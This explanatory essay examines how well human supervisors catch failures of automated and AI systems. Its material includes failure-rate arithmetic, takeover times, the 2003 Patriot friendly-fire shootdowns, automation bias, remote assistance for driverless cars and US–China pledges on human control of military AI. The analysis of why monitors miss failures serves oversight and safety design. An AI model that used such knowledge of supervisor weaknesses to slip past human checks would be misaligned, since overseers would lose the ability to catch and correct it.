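If a controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor stops nine of every ten such actions, one still gets through every 10,000 hours. That is ten times the maximum rate allowed for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. To meet the minimum for SIL 2, the supervisor could miss only one dangerous action in a thousand.

The combined failure rate is the controller's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor misses, so an assessor who doesn't know the controller's rate can't calculate the combined rate. A supervisor can therefore make a system safer without making an assessor much more confident about how safe it is.

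The supervisor's contribution to safety is also hard to measure, because good controllers rarely fail. If a controller fails once in 100,000 hours, a person who supervises it for 1,800 hours a year will see a failure about once every 55 years, on average. Engineers can stage faults in a simulator instead, but people who know they are being tested probably pay more attention than they would on an ordinary night shift.

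### Seconds in a car, a minute in air defence

The time available differs enormously between sectors. This table uses figures from the investigations of four accidents.

| Event | Time available | What people could do in it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxi, 2023 | 0.78 seconds from the woman landing in the lane to contact | Nothing, since drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond at night |
| Patriot battery, 2003 | About 1 minute to decide whether to fire | Query the aircraft's transponder and follow the firing rules |
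| Spain, 2025 | About 20 seconds between the first large disconnection and the next | Very little, so automatic protection had to respond |
| Ohio, 2003 | 41 minutes from the first major line trip to the last chance to prevent the blackout | Cut off customers, had they known about the trips |

Drivers need longer to react if they haven't been driving. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of people taking back control from an automated car. They took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. People holding a phone or tablet took longer. At 20 metres a second, the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, a car covers 54 metres in 2.7 seconds. Even after touching the wheel or the brake, the driver still has to work out what is happening.

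In many of these experiments, drivers get a warning when it is time to take over. A car can give such a warning only if its software detects that something is wrong, and in Tempe it didn't do so until just before impact.

In Ohio, the operators had plenty of time but no independent view of the grid, and they took about an hour and a half to start suspecting their alarm software. More time helps human supervisors only if something prompts them to check the system.

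### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years.

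In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. A descending aircraft could meet these criteria, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them.

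The crew then checked for a reply from the aircraft's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system, a transponder that answers a coded radio signal, and got none. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the aircrew no warning of it. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The computer had already classified the aircraft as a missile partly because of the missing reply, so the crew's check added little new information.

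The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, but that presumably includes more than the decision. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms.

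The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the computer's first classification had been right, waiting could have killed the crew. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

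Commanders responded to the loss by adding a human step. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. Hawley describes how this step contributed to the next shootdown. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. The first available launcher fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

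The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight because it judged that there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias. A reprimand would probably not have addressed the switch that left the system one order away from firing on its own.

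### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The automation did well at the job it was designed for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two shootdowns were a very low error rate per flight, about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts. This is the base-rate problem again. A crew could be right to trust the system on most days and still be badly wrong to trust it at the moment of firing.

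The Board judged that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed badly in exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, separately recommended reassessing how much expertise operators need.

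Britain's changes dealt with the aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail. By May 2004 the RAF was carrying out the British recommendations. These modest changes would probably have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry found that an encrypted reply would have prevented the attack.

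The American changes were harder to make. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army still didn't fully understand why automatic operation suits some kinds of air defence and not others.

### What monitoring does to people

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had been studying this problem since the Second World War.

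In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer move in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. The task is much duller than supervising a driverless car, but the participants knew that the signals would come and had nothing else to do.

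People also rely on an automatic aid instead of checking for themselves, a tendency called *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested this with 80 students on a simulated flight task. All of the students had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right.

When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it noticed only 59% of the events, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. Professional operators might do better than students, and they would have more to lose from a mistake. But the result shows that an independent view isn't enough if people stop looking at it, and the students had used the aid only very briefly.

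The Army's experience with the Patriot shows how trust builds over years. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft, and in 1984 the Army advised against using it. Ballistic missiles are too fast for operators to handle every step, so crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley writes that the Army's satisfaction with the results turned into complacency and unwarranted trust. A year later he warned system and training developers about using automatic mode, without success.

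Supervisors' skills can also fade. Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The nine security agencies that advised on AI in operational technology, including CISA, similarly warn that staff in power plants and control rooms who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI misses. CIGRE, the grid engineers' association, adds that people who oversee fewer decisions come to understand less about how the AI's decisions affect the grid.

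The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do if the AI is wrong. They also want people to take part in decisions, partly to keep them in practice. But an operator who runs the grid by hand one day a month gives up some of the AI's benefit on that day.

Staged faults can help supervisors stay vigilant. Airport X-ray machines, for example, insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, so screeners see threats far more often than real ones occur. A control room could do the same with false but realistic recommendations, as long as nobody could carry one out by mistake.

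### Where people do help

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report the attack as confirmed because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles (Malvisi, 2026, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*).

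Petrov's decision not to pass on the satellite warning is the best argument for human supervision. Nobody had programmed the system to check whether an attack was plausible. Petrov knew how wars start, and that knowledge didn't depend on the satellites. He also had a few minutes to think, which the Patriot crew didn't. But he had to break protocol, so he acted without the authority a supervisor should have. A different officer might have passed the warning on, and one success doesn't show how often people in that position get it right.

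In Xia's experiments, some AI models usually checked independent meters without being told to, which suggests that they can also doubt the information they are given. People may therefore not be the only ones who notice when a situation makes no sense. For now, a person still brings knowledge and experience that didn't come from the same training data, which matters when the concern is a common-cause failure.

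Human supervisors are most useful when the machine can wait. A driverless taxi on a blocked street can stop and request directions from a remote worker. The worker may take a minute to look at the camera images, which delays the passenger only slightly. California's outage reviewers can also take their time. In both cases, the designers chose decisions for human review that can safely be delayed.

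There also have to be enough supervisors. If 300 cars ask for help at the same moment and 20 workers need a minute for each, the last cars wait 15 minutes for an answer. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some asked remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo said the surge of requests caused a backlog, which left cars waiting and added to the congestion. Having enough staff for an average day is therefore poor evidence that there will be enough when many cars need help at once.

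The agencies advise particular caution when AI directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest requiring the system to stop and wait for a person when it reaches a safety threshold, sensors disagree or the equipment changes state. This works for a slow chemical process, but pausing could do harm on a grid that is losing one power station after another.

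### What does a promise of human control commit anyone to?

Governments have recently made several promises to keep people in control of military AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's official account said the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

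US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, but he described the agreement differently within one interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

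A promise to involve people in *any* military decision rules out an interceptor that fires at an incoming missile without approval. A promise that covers only *major* actions probably doesn't apply to a single attack drone. A promise that requires a person only for the *launch* might allow the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, since somebody reportedly chose the petrol station and sent the drone there.

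A requirement that people be "involved" is also weak. People were involved in both Patriot shootdowns. A crew decided to fire at the Tornado, and an officer gave the order that released the missile at the F/A-18. Either shootdown could happen again under a rule that required human involvement but set no standards for time, information or training. The Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is similarly weak, although its directive also requires testing and training.

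Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Thorbecke calls Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries.

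In an earlier, narrower but clearer agreement, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the agreement names one decision, both governments know what would break it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it "a good place to start" and said that neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

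Vague promises can have some value. Officials can cite them when negotiating something more exact, and a government that has made one publicly may find it harder to defend a fully autonomous attack. Bessent argues that competition over AI won't affect this agreement. Thorbecke thinks self-interest is more likely to produce progress than a top-down accord, and notes that the Chinese leadership has its own reasons to keep machines under control.

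A testable promise would have to specify which decisions it covers, how long the person has for each, what information they get from outside the AI system, and whether they can refuse without punishment. Inspectors could then run an exercise with false targets and count how many the operators reject. Neither government has offered anything like this, and both would have good military reasons to keep the results secret.
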